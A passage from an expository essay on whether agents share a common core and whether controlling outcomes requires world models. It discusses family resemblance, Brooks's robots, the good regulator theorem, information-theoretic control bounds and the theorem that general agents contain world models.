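Agents may resemble one another as members of a family do, even if the mechanism can differ from one agent to the next. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about games. Some have winners, some involve running about and some need only one player, but he could find nothing that all of them share. Things can resemble one another closely without a feature common to all of them. Suppose there are four properties and four systems, and each system lacks a different property. Any two systems then share two properties, but no property belongs to all four systems.

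Familiar agents overlap in a similar way. A person compares plans as a chess program does, has self-repairing membranes as a bacterium does, and regulates temperature by feedback as a thermostat does. The other three have much less in common with one another. All four respond to their surroundings, but so does a wooden door that swells in damp weather. On this view, nothing that all agents share distinguishes them from everything else.

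SJ Beard's *Agency is not a natural kind* describes agency as emerging from other phenomena, such as boundary maintenance, self-modelling and information processing. For Beard, a natural kind has either a clear boundary or a clear property that things possess to some degree, and agency has neither. (Kolchinsky and Wolpert's semantic information is a candidate for such a property.) One reader replied that many useful concepts in biology might fail this standard too, so the argument could prove too much. Another pointed out that ethics, finance and AI textbooks use "agent" in different senses, and that something can be an agent in only some of them. If these different senses were the only reason agents lacked a common core, that lack would be a fact about the word, as it is with "bank". The view is more interesting when applied to systems that all meet one standard, such as agent-like behaviour.

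### The comparison with life

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, compared agency with life in *We are confused about agency* (2026). Researchers who want a mathematical theory of agents often use the title phrase, which suggests that they lack even the right concepts. Wyeth is about 65 per cent confident that this suggestion is wrong. Biology has general principles, such as Darwinian evolution, and thermodynamics limits what any organism can do, but organisms work by many mechanisms. He thinks that agents likewise face hard limits and tend to solve common problems in similar ways, but work by various mechanisms.

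Agents could be a family the way eyes are. Humans and octopuses both have a single lens that focuses light on a retina, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. Insects see through many small lenses, and the laws of optics limit all three. A world model might be like the single lens, a good solution that many agents reach independently and others do without.

The comparison with life is awkward in one respect, because living things do have a common core. All known cells store their genes in DNA and build proteins with ribosomes, using nearly the same genetic code. Biologists explain this by common descent. Bacteria, thermostats and chess programs did not inherit their mechanisms from a common ancestor, so common descent gives no reason to expect a similar core among agents.

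A unified theory of agents could exist even if agents had no common structure. Darwin's theory, for example, unifies biology by describing how populations change rather than a structure inside each organism.

One commenter on the essay calls agents "an empirical cluster" with typical properties, such as learning and planning to steer towards narrow targets, but no sharp natural definition. When asked about a list of cases, the commenter counted a nematode worm, an ant swarm and Amazon as agents, rejected evolution, and called a thermostat either a very weak agent or none at all. The commenter found it only sometimes useful to think of the United Kingdom as an agent. Such uneven answers would be expected if agents were a cluster, but they would also be likely if agents had a common core that nobody had found yet.

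### Whether limited reasoners have a complete theory

Wyeth accepts that expected-utility theory works well for ideal agents, but he doesn't expect a very clean theory of agents with limited time and memory. Chess helps explain why. Perfect play has a short description: the player labels every finished game a win, a loss or a draw, then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. By a common estimate there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, so no physical player can do this. Real programs rely on shortcuts, such as stored openings, rough scores for positions and tables of solved endings. The best mixture depends on the hardware and the time limit, and the description of perfect play doesn't help much in choosing it.

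This is only an illustration. Wyeth appeals to intuitions from theoretical computer science, not to a proof, and his essay series *Meta-theory of rationality* lists as an open question how elegant algorithms for intelligence should be.

A reader named Richard objected that the anomalies and limitations of expected-utility theory suggest that a much better theory is waiting to be found. He added that physicists before Einstein had many accurate equations that used space and time, but would have been wrong to conclude that they understood those concepts. Wyeth replied that there is some reason to expect a single elegant theory in physics, whereas different aspects of limited reasoning may need different theories. Richard then accepted that his argument depended on there being a clean theory of limited agents to discover.

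Another reader tried to give a reason to expect a clean theory of agents with a limit *b* on their resources. Such a theory should turn into the theory of ideal agents as *b* grows without bound, much as a new physical theory reproduces an older one wherever the older one works. Wyeth answered that a clean theory would have to meet this condition, but that the condition doesn't show that such a theory exists. He seems right, since a patchwork of unrelated shortcuts could also approach perfect play as computers get faster.

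A reader named Tsvi objected to the comparison with life. Wyeth had argued that economics, statistics, game theory and other fields already share powerful concepts for describing agents, and Tsvi replied that one could have said the same of biology before Darwin. Wyeth thought that biology then lacked even a partial answer to central questions, such as where species come from, and that today's understanding of agency is more formal and unified than biology was in 1800. But he wondered whether, by his own standard, he would have mistaken Lamarck's account of adaptation for a well-developed theory. That is a serious worry, since Lamarck published his account in 1809, fifty years before *On the Origin of Species*.

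Tsvi added that people can deeply understand a system even if some of its detail is irreducible. A laptop's operating system needs separate code for the keyboard, the screen and the wifi, but it is built in principled layers, so people can understand it far better than they could unstructured machine code.

These historical parallels show that a rich literature is weak evidence against the possibility of a better theory. They are also selective, because they come from physics and biology, where a unifying theory did arrive. Wyeth offered embryos and ecosystems as systems whose development probably has no short explanation. Tsvi considered them poor comparisons, since a mind can aim itself at a target, while an embryo is fairly easy to push off its path and will not return to it. That last claim is doubtful for some embryos, since the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo can each grow into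 a complete, smaller larva when separated.

### Robots without a central model

The robots that roboticist Rodney Brooks built at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory are the best-known engineering case for the family view. In the usual robot design of the time, one module turned sensor readings into a symbolic description of the world and another reasoned about that description, so no module could produce behaviour alone. In Brooks's subsumption architecture, each layer connects sensing to action and produces its own behaviour, and engineers make the robot more capable by adding layers.

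Brooks's *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) describes how this worked in Allen, his first robot, which sensed distances by sonar. Its lowest layer treated each echo as a push away from an obstacle, with a strength of one over the distance squared, and added the pushes together. An obstacle 1 metre ahead gives a backward push of 1, and one 2 metres to the left gives a rightward push of 1/4. The total push points about 14 degrees to the right of straight back. Allen moved in the direction of the total push if it was strong enough. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it.

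The middle layer chose a random direction about every ten seconds and added it to the pushes. In this example, adding a rightward pull of strength 1 makes the total point about 51 degrees to the right of straight back, so Allen wanders while still responding to the obstacles. The top layer used the sonar to look for distant places and replaced the random direction with a heading towards one of them. Since the pushes could still divert the robot, this layer measured how far Allen had moved and sent corrections.

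Each layer is a network of simple machines with a few registers and timers. A new layer can block the messages on an existing wire or substitute its own. A message from the new layer controls the wire for two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds in most of the robots, so the layer must keep sending messages to stay in control. In the original version, the machines shared no memory, so they had no common place to store a world model.

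Tom and Jerry, two identical toy cars, needed even less. Each had four sensors that detected only whether something was near, and its three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One behaviour drove the car towards anything that moved, while another stopped it before a collision. Together they made the car follow people at a short distance, although no part of the car represented that distance or the goal of keeping it. A later robot, Herbert, had 24 small processors, 30 infrared sensors and an arm. Its builders intended it to collect soda cans from people's desks.

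Brooks justified the design by claiming that "the world is its own best model". A stored map of an office is wrong as soon as someone moves a chair, but the office itself is always complete and up to date, so a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough. *Intelligence without representation* (Brooks, 1991) went further, describing a robot with neither a central representation nor a central system.

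Brooks also appealed to evolution. He dated single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates to 550 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that moving and reacting are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. If so, explicit planning is a late addition to a few agents and not the core of all of them. He acknowledged that progress might instead have sped up because symbols were the key invention, but answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than his. That comparison covered only the robots of 1990, so it can't settle a question about agents in general.

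*Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020), a retrospective, quotes Brooks's later remark that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all. He had called the pushes in the robot Allen an internal representation. Allen lacked information from which to predict the effects of its actions. Its designers knew that moving with the push would take it away from obstacles, but nothing in the robot predicted this.

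Sensing can replace prediction only when the present state of the world is enough to act on. A chess player can see the current position but has to predict what would follow each move, because a move cannot be taken back once it is tried. Richens and colleagues offer their theorem on world models as an answer to Brooks for agents that must achieve many different goals. Brooks's robot Allen had modest goals, and it probably does not meet Wentworth's requirement that a system control distant parts of the world despite disturbances. Brooks's robots are counterexamples to the claim that every system with agent-like behaviour has a central world model, but not to the claim that the most capable ones do.

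### Goals, knowledge, planning and action in separate places

*Decomposing Agency* (2024) divides agency into four features: goals, awareness of the situation, the capacity to plan, and the capacity to act. One system can supply some of these to another. Google Maps supplies plans for reaching any address but has no goal of getting there itself, and a doctor treating a patient in a coma can supply everything except the goals, which come from the patient's wishes.

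The features can be spread widely, as in a delivery company that promises every parcel by noon. The owners set that goal in a written contract and then go on holiday. A bridge closes at eight in the morning, and a traffic service reports it. A dispatcher, who knows that one customer's back gate is locked on Tuesdays, enters both facts into a routing program. The program calculates that one van will run forty minutes late and moves six of its parcels to another. The drivers follow the new directions, perhaps without knowing about the promise, and every parcel arrives by noon.

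The company has steered the world to a narrow target despite a disturbance, but none of its parts did so alone. The routing program would work just as well for someone with a different goal, such as a burglar planning a trip. If the owners replace the noon promise with a rule to use as little fuel as possible, the program returns different routes and the vans take them. The same flexibility distinguished the engineer's controller from the metal strip. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle contest the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual, and the company gives some reason to share their doubt.

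The company is a weak example for the family view because it still has all four features, even though they are not together in one place. *Decomposing Agency* suggests that an effective agent must have all four, even if they are hopelessly intertwined. This is close to the architectural view, except that it doesn't require separate modules. To argue against a common core, a defender of the family view needs systems that behave like agents but lack at least one of the features. The thermostat and Tom and Jerry are better candidates than the company, because nothing in them plans.

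Separation also has drawbacks, which may explain why many agents keep their parts together. The dispatcher has to know which facts matter to the plan, and a program that never receives the news about the gate will send a van there anyway. It is an open question how large these drawbacks are. According to a co-author's review about a year later, *Decomposing Agency* raised many more questions than it answered, and progress on them had been limited.

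A reader of *Decomposing Agency* preferred to test only whether a system can maintain its own boundary, which is close to the physical view. The company may pass because it replaces drivers who leave and repairs its vans, but the answer could depend on whether a routing program rented from another firm counts as part of the company.

### What would count against the view

The view that agents are a family with no common core is compatible with almost any finding. If researchers find a world model in one agent but not in another, defenders can say that only the first has that family trait. Evidence that some trained networks rely on collections of shallow rules would fit the view, and so would evidence that others plan. The view yields a prediction only if its defenders say in advance what they expect researchers to find inside particular agents.

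Researchers could test the family view by first choosing a set of systems purely for their behaviour. The systems should have independent origins, such as an insect, a trained network and a company, and should keep reaching their targets under the same broad range of disturbances. Researchers would then look for one specified structure in all of them, and in equally complicated things that have no target. If half of the comparison group had the structure and it had no connection with agency, the chance of finding it in all ten of ten agents would be about one in a thousand. Finding it in all ten would therefore be strong evidence against the family view, especially if disabling the structure stopped each system from reaching its target.

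The family view would also be weakened if the inner organisation of systems became more alike as they had to cope with more varied conditions. The differences among simple agents would then look like a result of their easy tasks. A selection theorem could show that this convergence has to happen. The family view would gain support if two systems handled the same wide range of conditions equally well but shared no structure that a swelling door lacks.

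If the same structure were found in agents with independent origins, a defender of the family view could still point to the thermostat, which behaves like an agent in a small way and would lack the structure. This reply would preserve the claim that no structure is common to all agents, but it would concede most of what proponents of the architectural view want to show. Agents with independent origins could not have inherited the structure from a common ancestor, so its presence in all of them would need another explanation, most likely the demands of the task.

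## Does controlling an outcome require information about the world?

The demands of a task can explain why agents share a structure only if the task can't be done without that structure. The easiest case to study is a system with one fixed goal. In the examples so far, the thermostat rule uses information about the room to control it, while the jammed heater controls the room without any. Several theorems show when information becomes necessary, some for information about the present state of the world and others for information about how the world responds to actions.

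### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. More than 1,700 works have cited the paper (Harwood, 2024, *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*), but people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

The theorem has three variables: the system's state, the regulator's action, and the outcome, which the state and action together determine. The regulator observes the state completely before it acts. A good regulator makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible and has no unnecessary complexity, meaning that it never picks at random between actions that have the same result. Conant and Ashby prove that a good regulator's action is a function of the system's state, so it always does the same thing in the same state.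 They call any regulator with this property a model of the system.

The proof depends on the fact that choosing at random between different outcomes raises entropy. Suppose a room ends the day mild 60 per cent of the time and hot 40 per cent of the time, giving an entropy of 0.97 bits. On the fifth of days that start foggy, the regulator tosses a coin between an action that makes the room mild and one that makes it hot. If it always took the first action on those days, the room would be mild 70 per cent of the time and the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. A regulator that has already minimised entropy can't lower it this way, so any coin tosses it still makes must be between actions with the same outcome. The second condition rules those out.

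A constant policy can satisfy the theorem. Suppose a heater that runs all day always leaves the room hot by evening, while a heater that stays off leaves it cold or mild depending on the morning. If the heater is jammed on, the outcome has zero entropy, the lowest possible, and the heater's action is never random. That action is also a function of the morning's state, because a function may give the same output for every input. The jammed heater is therefore a good regulator and, in Conant and Ashby's sense, a model of the room, even though it would do the same thing in any other room. It counts as good even if its owner wanted a mild room, because low entropy only requires the outcome to be predictable.

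*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that a regulator would also count as a model if it merely copied the system's state to its output. Such a regulator receives the state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) similarly judges the main theorem correct but trivial.

In Wentworth's first repair, the regulator can't see the system's state and has to act on an observation that is only evidence about it. The repair also replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility as the goal. If two observations imply the same probabilities for the system's state, the regulator faces the same choice after either one, so the same action is best. A regulator that doesn't vary its actions needlessly therefore acts as if it worked out these probabilities from the observation and then used only them to choose an action.

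*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) proves the corresponding result for minimum entropy and allows random influences on both the system and the outcome. Entropy is harder to handle because a regulator cannot minimise it one observation at a time. Suppose a controller always makes the room hot after a cold morning and mild after a warm one. The outcome has zero entropy given either kind of morning, but if the two kinds are equally common, its overall entropy is 1 bit.

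Harwood's proof therefore compares whole policies. It fixes what the regulator does after every observation but one, and considers a random choice between two actions after that one. The overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions that each action would produce alone. A mixture's entropy is at least the average entropy of its parts, and higher if the parts differ. So always taking at least one of the two actions would give lower entropy than choosing randomly, unless both lead to the same distribution.

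Harwood emphasises that this result concerns only inputs and outputs, so it implies nothing about the regulator's internal structure, and a constant policy may still satisfy it. A reader objected that none of these theorems cover a room thermostat, which regulates a real room without modelling anything. The regulator in these theorems acts once and gets no feedback from the outcome, whereas a thermostat repeatedly responds to the temperature it controls. Harwood replied that the setup is a toy model and that he was not trying to build better thermostats.

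### How much an observation can add

The good regulator theorems do not measure how much information a controller needs. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved a bound that does, having published an earlier version in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They distinguish open-loop controllers, which act without observing the system, from closed-loop controllers, whose actions depend on its state. Let *X* be the state before the action, *X*′ the state afterwards and *C* the action. The theorem is

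*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*′) ≤ Δ*H*max + *I*(*X*; *C*).

The left side is the reduction in entropy the controller achieves. On the right, Δ*H*max is the largest reduction any controller could achieve without observing the system, from any starting distribution. The last term is the mutual information between the starting state and the action. Each bit of reduction beyond Δ*H*max therefore requires at least one bit of mutual information.

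Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so its state has an entropy of 1 bit, and a controller can either keep the lamp as it is or flip it. A controller that cannot observe the lamp cannot reduce this entropy. Keeping the lamp as it is changes nothing, and flipping it only swaps the probabilities of on and off, whatever they are, so the most entropy a controller can remove without observing the lamp (the open-loop maximum) is zero. A controller that observes the lamp can flip it only when it is on. The lamp then always ends up off, its entropy falls by 1 bit, and the action carries 1 bit of information about the starting state. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, both the information and the entropy reduction drop to 0.53 bits.

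If the controller also has a third action, "reset", which turns the lamp off whatever its state, it can remove the full bit of entropy by resetting every time, without observing anything. The open-loop maximum is then 1 bit, which is all the entropy the lamp has, so the theorem no longer implies that a successful controller's actions carry information about the lamp's state. A controller that looks and then keeps or flips still works, and its actions still carry 1 bit, but someone who sees only that the lamp always ends up off can no longer infer that the controller observed it. The need for information therefore depends on the available actions as well as on the outcome. If some action leads to the target from every state, as it does for the jammed heater, the controller needs no information about the state.

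The proof groups the cases by the controller's action. Within the group of cases where the controller flips the lamp, the action never varies, so the controller does no better than an open-loop controller that faces that narrower range of starting states. The open-loop maximum therefore applies to each group, and on average

*H*(*X*′|*C*) ≥ *H*(*X*|*C*) − Δ*H*max,

where each term with a bar is the average entropy that remains once you know the action. Knowing the action cannot raise the average entropy of the final state, so *H*(*X*′) is at least as large as *H*(*X*′|*C*). The theorem follows because *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*C*) is the mutual information.

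The grouping also explains why the open-loop maximum has to cover every starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a lock has sixteen positions, numbered 0 to 15, and a key for each. The matching key moves the lock to position 0, and any other key moves it at random to one of positions 1 to 15. The lock starts in position 5 or position 9 with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. A controller that always tries key 5 leaves the lock with 2.95 bits of entropy, while one that observes the position first leaves it with none. One bit of observation therefore improves the result by almost 3 bits. The theorem still holds, because no controller can reduce this lock's entropy without observing it, whatever the starting distribution, and the observing controller reduces it by exactly the 1 bit it observed. The limit of one extra bit of control per bit of information applies only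 relative to the best open-loop reduction across all starting distributions.

A controller can also have information and fail to use it. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that takes a noisy measurement of a quantity and then subtracts the measured value. Suppose a room's temperature varies around its target along a bell curve, and the thermometer's errors are just as large as that variation. If the controller corrects by the full reading, it replaces the room's variation with the thermometer's errors and doesn't reduce the entropy, even though the reading carries half a bit of information about the temperature. Correcting by half the reading instead halves the variance, which reduces the entropy by exactly half a bit.

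All of this information is about the system's state when the controller acts. It doesn't have to last beyond that moment, so it falls short of a world model. A metal strip can supply it by bending with the air temperature, even though the strip contains no information about what the heater will do.

### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much information an optimal policy gives about how its environment responds to actions, in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, a retitled version of their paper on optimal reward maximizers. The environment is a controlled Markov process with *n* states and *m* actions, and the policy observes its state completely. An observer knows the states, actions and reward, but starts out treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally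 likely. If policies are deterministic and have no memory, learning which one is optimal gives the observer exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment.

For example, a room with three states and two actions has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such policies, because each policy chooses "on" or "off" for each state. Suppose the reward is 1 when the room is mild and 0 otherwise. If each policy is optimal in one-eighth of the possible rooms, learning which policy is optimal rules out the other seven-eighths of the rooms. This gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the room, or 1 bit for each state.

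The shares are equal by a swapping argument. In any room where the thermostat rule is the only optimal policy, we can swap what the two switch positions do when the room is mild and leave everything else unchanged. In the example room, "on" would then keep a mild room mild with probability 0.7, and "off" would do so with probability 0.4. A new rule that chooses "on" in a cold or mild room and "off" in a hot one affects the new room exactly as the thermostat rule affected the old one. Every other policy also has a match, so the new rule is the only optimal one in the new room. The swap is reversible and does not change the volume of any set of rooms, so the two rules are optimal in equally large sets. Similar swaps connect any two of the eight policies.

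The proof also has to deal with ties between policies. In the example room, the thermostat rule never makes a cold or mild room hot, so if the room starts cold or mild, a policy that differs only by choosing "on" in a hot room does just as well. The tie exists because some of the transition probabilities are exactly zero. Harwood and colleagues show that environments with ties take up none of the volume of possible environments, just as a line takes up none of the area of a square. This is true for any reward that depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. It holds whether the policy maximises total reward over a fixed period, average reward in the long run, or a sum that gives less weight to later rewards, apart from one minor exception for rewards over a single step.

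Three bits are a small part of a full description of the room. Each of its six combinations of state and action has two free probabilities, since the third follows from them, and writing all twelve to two decimal places would take about 74 bits.

The figure of three bits also depends on the observer's prior, the probabilities the observer assigns to different environments before learning the policy. The proof covers the uniform prior and any other prior that stays the same after relabeling the actions in any state. Some realistic priors do not meet this condition. An observer who knows that the heater's wiring is either normal or fully reversed, with an even chance of each, learns only one bit from the optimal policy, and one who already knows how the room responds learns nothing.

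A constant policy can provide the same three bits. An observer who learns that "always on" is optimal for keeping a room hot can infer that "on" is the better choice in every state. But a heater jammed on doesn't encode this fact, and it would stay in the same position if the wiring were reversed. The information comes from the match between policy and environment, and the observer has to know that the policy is optimal to extract it. The policies of a town's heaters carry information about the rooms if an engineer gave each room its own optimal policy, but not if every heater is jammed on, even in rooms where "always on" happens to be optimal.

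Harwood and colleagues leave policies with memory, random policies and partly hidden environments to later work. They also leave open how much a nearly optimal policy reveals, which matters because real agents are rarely optimal.

### Cancelling a repeating disturbance

In the discussion about thermostats, Harwood recommended the internal model principle as a similar result for systems that run continuously. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (1976), mainly for linear systems, where effects add together and are proportional to their causes. The principle applies to controllers that bring an error to zero and keep it there despite a disturbance with a lasting pattern, such as a constant push or a regular oscillation, even if the system differs slightly from its design. Any such controller must receive feedback about the error and contain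 a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

Suppose machinery next door makes a room alternate hourly between 4 degrees too warm and 4 degrees too cool. A controller observes only the error, which is the difference between the room's temperature and its target, and applies a correction each hour. Once the error reaches zero, the controller must continue to apply corrections of −4, +4, −4 and so on to keep it there. Its input is then always zero, so it must generate the alternation itself.

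The controller can do this by storing one number, its last correction. Each hour, it reverses the sign of that correction and adds half of the last error. If it starts with no correction, the errors are 4, −2, 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the corrections settle into the required alternation. A controller that stores no correction and applies half of the last error leaves the room alternating between about 2.7 degrees too warm and 2.7 degrees too cool.

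The requirement that the controller tolerate small changes is essential. A controller with a second sensor that measured the machinery's effect in advance could apply an equal and opposite correction without storing any pattern. But if the heater delivered only 90 per cent of each correction, this controller would leave an error of 0.4 degrees indefinitely. The controller with the stored number would still bring the error to zero, shrinking it by 45 per cent each hour.

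Unlike the theorems above, the internal model principle requires the controller to contain a specific thing, a model of the disturbance, though not of the whole room. For a constant draught, a running total of past errors is enough, and few people would call that a world model. A simple thermostat does not need even this, because it lets the temperature drift within a band around the target instead of holding the error at exactly zero.

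### Storing a summary for an unknown task

Wentworth's main repair of the good regulator theorem also concerns what the regulator stores. The regulator first receives some data and keeps only a summary of it. A second piece of information then determines which task the regulator faces before it acts. Wentworth assumes that storage uses resources, so the summary contains as little information as possible without making any decision worse.

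For example, suppose a trader studies the evening sky and writes a note. The next morning, the trader remembers only the note and can buy a ticket that pays 1 dollar if it rains. If the price is always 50 cents, the note only needs to record whether rain is more likely than not. If the price could be anything, the note has to distinguish a 60 per cent chance of rain from a 70 per cent chance, because a ticket at 65 cents is a bad purchase in the first case and a good one in the second. The same is true of any two different probabilities, since some price always lies between them. But two skies that both imply a 60 per cent chance lead to the same decision at every price, so the shortest adequate note records only the probability of rain.

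Wentworth proves a general version of this. His proof assumes the possible tasks vary enough that any two different sets of probabilities for the system's state lead to different best strategies in at least one task. The stored summary then corresponds one to one with the probabilities that the data imply, and he calls it a model in this sense.

This conclusion is about a variable inside the regulator, but the theorem already assumes a separate store that all the early data must pass through. The theorem also doesn't specify the summary's form, so the trader could write the note in code or spread it over several scraps of paper. One commenter concluded that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments, and that this may be provable under plausible conditions. The theorem gives some reason to expect this, but real networks are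 not exactly optimal and do not store the least information possible. The theorem also implies little about a system with one fixed task, like the trader who always faces the same price.

### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots, have built many systems that perform tasks without any apparent model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues accept that these systems make it hard to extend Conant and Ashby's theorem beyond its restricted setup. They prove instead that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses.

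An observer can construct such an interpretation by listing, for each internal state of a machine, the conditions of the environment from which the machine would continue to succeed. The observer then treats the list as the machine's belief that the environment is in one of those conditions. If the belief is true now, the machine will continue to succeed after the next step, so the environment's next condition must be on the list for the machine's next internal state, which makes the next belief true as well.

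Suppose the task is to keep the example room hot. The jammed heater has one internal state and will succeed as long as the room starts hot. An observer can therefore interpret it as always believing that the room is hot. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model may be trivial in such cases, and they regard it as something the observer imposes on the system. Their theorem connects the belief to success in a real environment, a connection that Biehl and Virgo's earlier conditions did not require. However, the theorem does not distinguish the jammed heater from a controller that stores and consults a table of probabilities.

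### Carrying information and containing a model

A door key shows that something can carry information without containing a model that it uses. If a lock has five pins, each with ten possible heights, the key that opens it carries 5 log₂ 10 = 16.6 bits about the lock, by the same arithmetic as the *n* log *m* result. A locksmith who knows that the key fits can measure its cuts, work out the heights of the pins and predict which other keys would open the lock. The key works because its shape fits the lock, and it makes no predictions and has no part that stores information for another part to use.

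A policy for one fixed goal can fit its environment in the same way. None of these theorems requires a controller with one fixed goal to contain a general world model. The internal model principle does require it to reproduce the pattern of a lasting disturbance in order to cancel that disturbance exactly. Someone who knows that the thermostat rule is optimal for keeping the room mild can infer that "off" is the better choice when the room is mild, but not that "on" would make the room hot with probability 0.6. The engineer's controller needs that probability to plan for a hot room, and the metal strip does not contain it.

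## Does competence at many goals require a world model?

The metal strip works without most of the table because its goal and its room never change. A controller has a harder task if someone alters the room or keeps giving it new goals, and researchers have proved a theorem about each case.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that can adapt to enough different alterations of its environment must have learned a causal model of it, meaning a model of what causes what. Nayebi points out that their proof assumes the agent's policy makes no random choices and has limited regret even in the worst case, so the agent cannot do badly in any of the altered environments.

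Causal knowledge includes more than a table of probabilities. Suppose the heater has a fuel valve and a small lamp that shines whenever the valve is open. The open valve may power the lamp, or the lamp's light may open the valve through a sensor. Pressing the switch gives the same results either way, so both designs have the same table. But if someone removes the bulb, the heater keeps working in the first design and stops in the second. An agent therefore needs to know which design it has if it must cope with missing bulbs, but not if it only receives new goals in an intact house. Richens and colleagues use an abstract version of this argument to show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

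Some causal knowledge is unnecessary even for perfect success at new goals. In an example close to one of Nayebi's, a hidden coin toss determines whether pressing a button turns on a light. In a plain machine, either of two buttons turns the light on if the toss is heads. In a reversing machine, the left button turns it on for heads and the right button for tails. Each button turns the light on half the time in both machines. If you press the left button and the light comes on, the right button would have done the same in the plain machine but not in the reversing one. An agent could use either machine as well as possible without knowing which one it had.

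### Goal depth and failure rate

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. It applies to goal-conditioned policies, which map a goal and the history so far to an action. The engineer's controller is such a policy, but the metal strip is not, because nobody can give it a goal. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent fully observes the environment's state and never chooses at random.

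A basic goal is a set of acceptable combinations of state and action, together with when one of them must occur: now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues write these goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Basic goals can form a sequence, such as "eventually press 'on' while the room is mild, then have a hot room at the next step". If the room stays mild after the press, the agent has failed and cannot try again. The goal depth, *n*, is the number of basic goals in the sequence, here two.

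A goal can join several sequences with "or", in which case the agent succeeds if it completes any of them. The goal's depth is that of its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to choose whichever option is more likely to succeed.

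The failure rate, δ, expresses regret as a proportion. For every goal up to depth *n*, an agent with failure rate δ has at least 1 − δ times the best possible policy's probability of success. If the best policy would succeed 40 per cent of the time, for example, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 36 per cent of the time. This condition concerns only performance and assumes nothing about how the agent works, how it learned, or whether its preferences satisfy conditions like Savage's.

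### How a first choice measures a probability

The proof uses the agent's own choices to measure the environment. Suppose the room is cold and an observer wants to find the probability that pressing "on" in a mild room makes it hot, which is 0.6 in the table. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press "on" now, and then, in the next ten attempts at pressing "on" in a mild room, make the room hot at most six times;
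- press "off" now, and then, in the next ten such attempts, make the room hot more than six times.

The goal has depth 21 because the first press counts as one step and each attempt counts as two (pressing "on" in a mild room, then getting the specified result).

The agent can always bring the room back to mild between attempts, and it has no deadline. Each attempt makes the room hot with probability 0.6 whatever the agent does elsewhere, so its only important decision is the first press. The table shows what an optimal agent does if the observer replaces six with another number, *k*.

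| *k* | Chance of at most *k* hot results | Chance of more than *k* hot results | First press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | off |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | off |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.38 | on |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.17 | on |

The observer tries every *k* from 0 to 10 and notes where the first press changes from "off" to "on". For an optimal agent, this happens at the median number of hot results, 6, which gives an estimate of 6/10, or 0.6. The estimate depends only on what the agent would do first, so the observer never has to watch the room. The observer can recover the rest of the table by using similar goals for the other combinations of state, action and next state. The same procedure works for every agent and environment that meet the theorem's conditions.

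An imperfect agent gives a less exact estimate. With a failure rate of 0.1, it must still change at 6, because pressing "on" at *k* = 5 would give it a 37 per cent chance of success when it could have had 63 per cent. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could change at 5, 6 or 7, and the estimate would lie between 0.5 and 0.7.

### How accurate the recovered model is

The general bound comes from the spread in the number of hot results. In *N* attempts at something with probability *P*, the number of successes averages *NP* and has a standard deviation of √(*NP*(1 − *P*)). An agent with failure rate δ has to change its first press within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of that average. Further out, one way of achieving the goal is so much less likely than the other that a competent agent cannot choose it. Dividing this distance by *N* gives the possible error in the estimate, and *N* attempts require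 goals of depth *n* = 2*N* + 1. If *P̂* is the estimate, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and about 0.033 for goals of depth 501. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, reveals the probability to within 0.1 at depth 501. An agent that fails often therefore still needs an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. When δ is very small, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/*n*.

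Rare events are an exception. If *P* = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the error at depth 51 can be as large as 0.0067, nearly seven times *P*, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the condition. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons or imperfect success need only a sparse model of the more common events.

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only immediate goals need no such model. Suppose the room is mild and the goal is a hot room at the next step. An optimal agent presses "on", which has a 0.6 chance of success, because "off" has none. It would also press "on" if the chances were 0.02 and 0.01, and it could do so if the two buttons had identical effects. An observer learns that "on" is at least as good as "off" for this goal but cannot put any limits on either probability. They prove that the same is true of every transition probability,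 even if the agent is optimal at all immediate goals.

### The experiment

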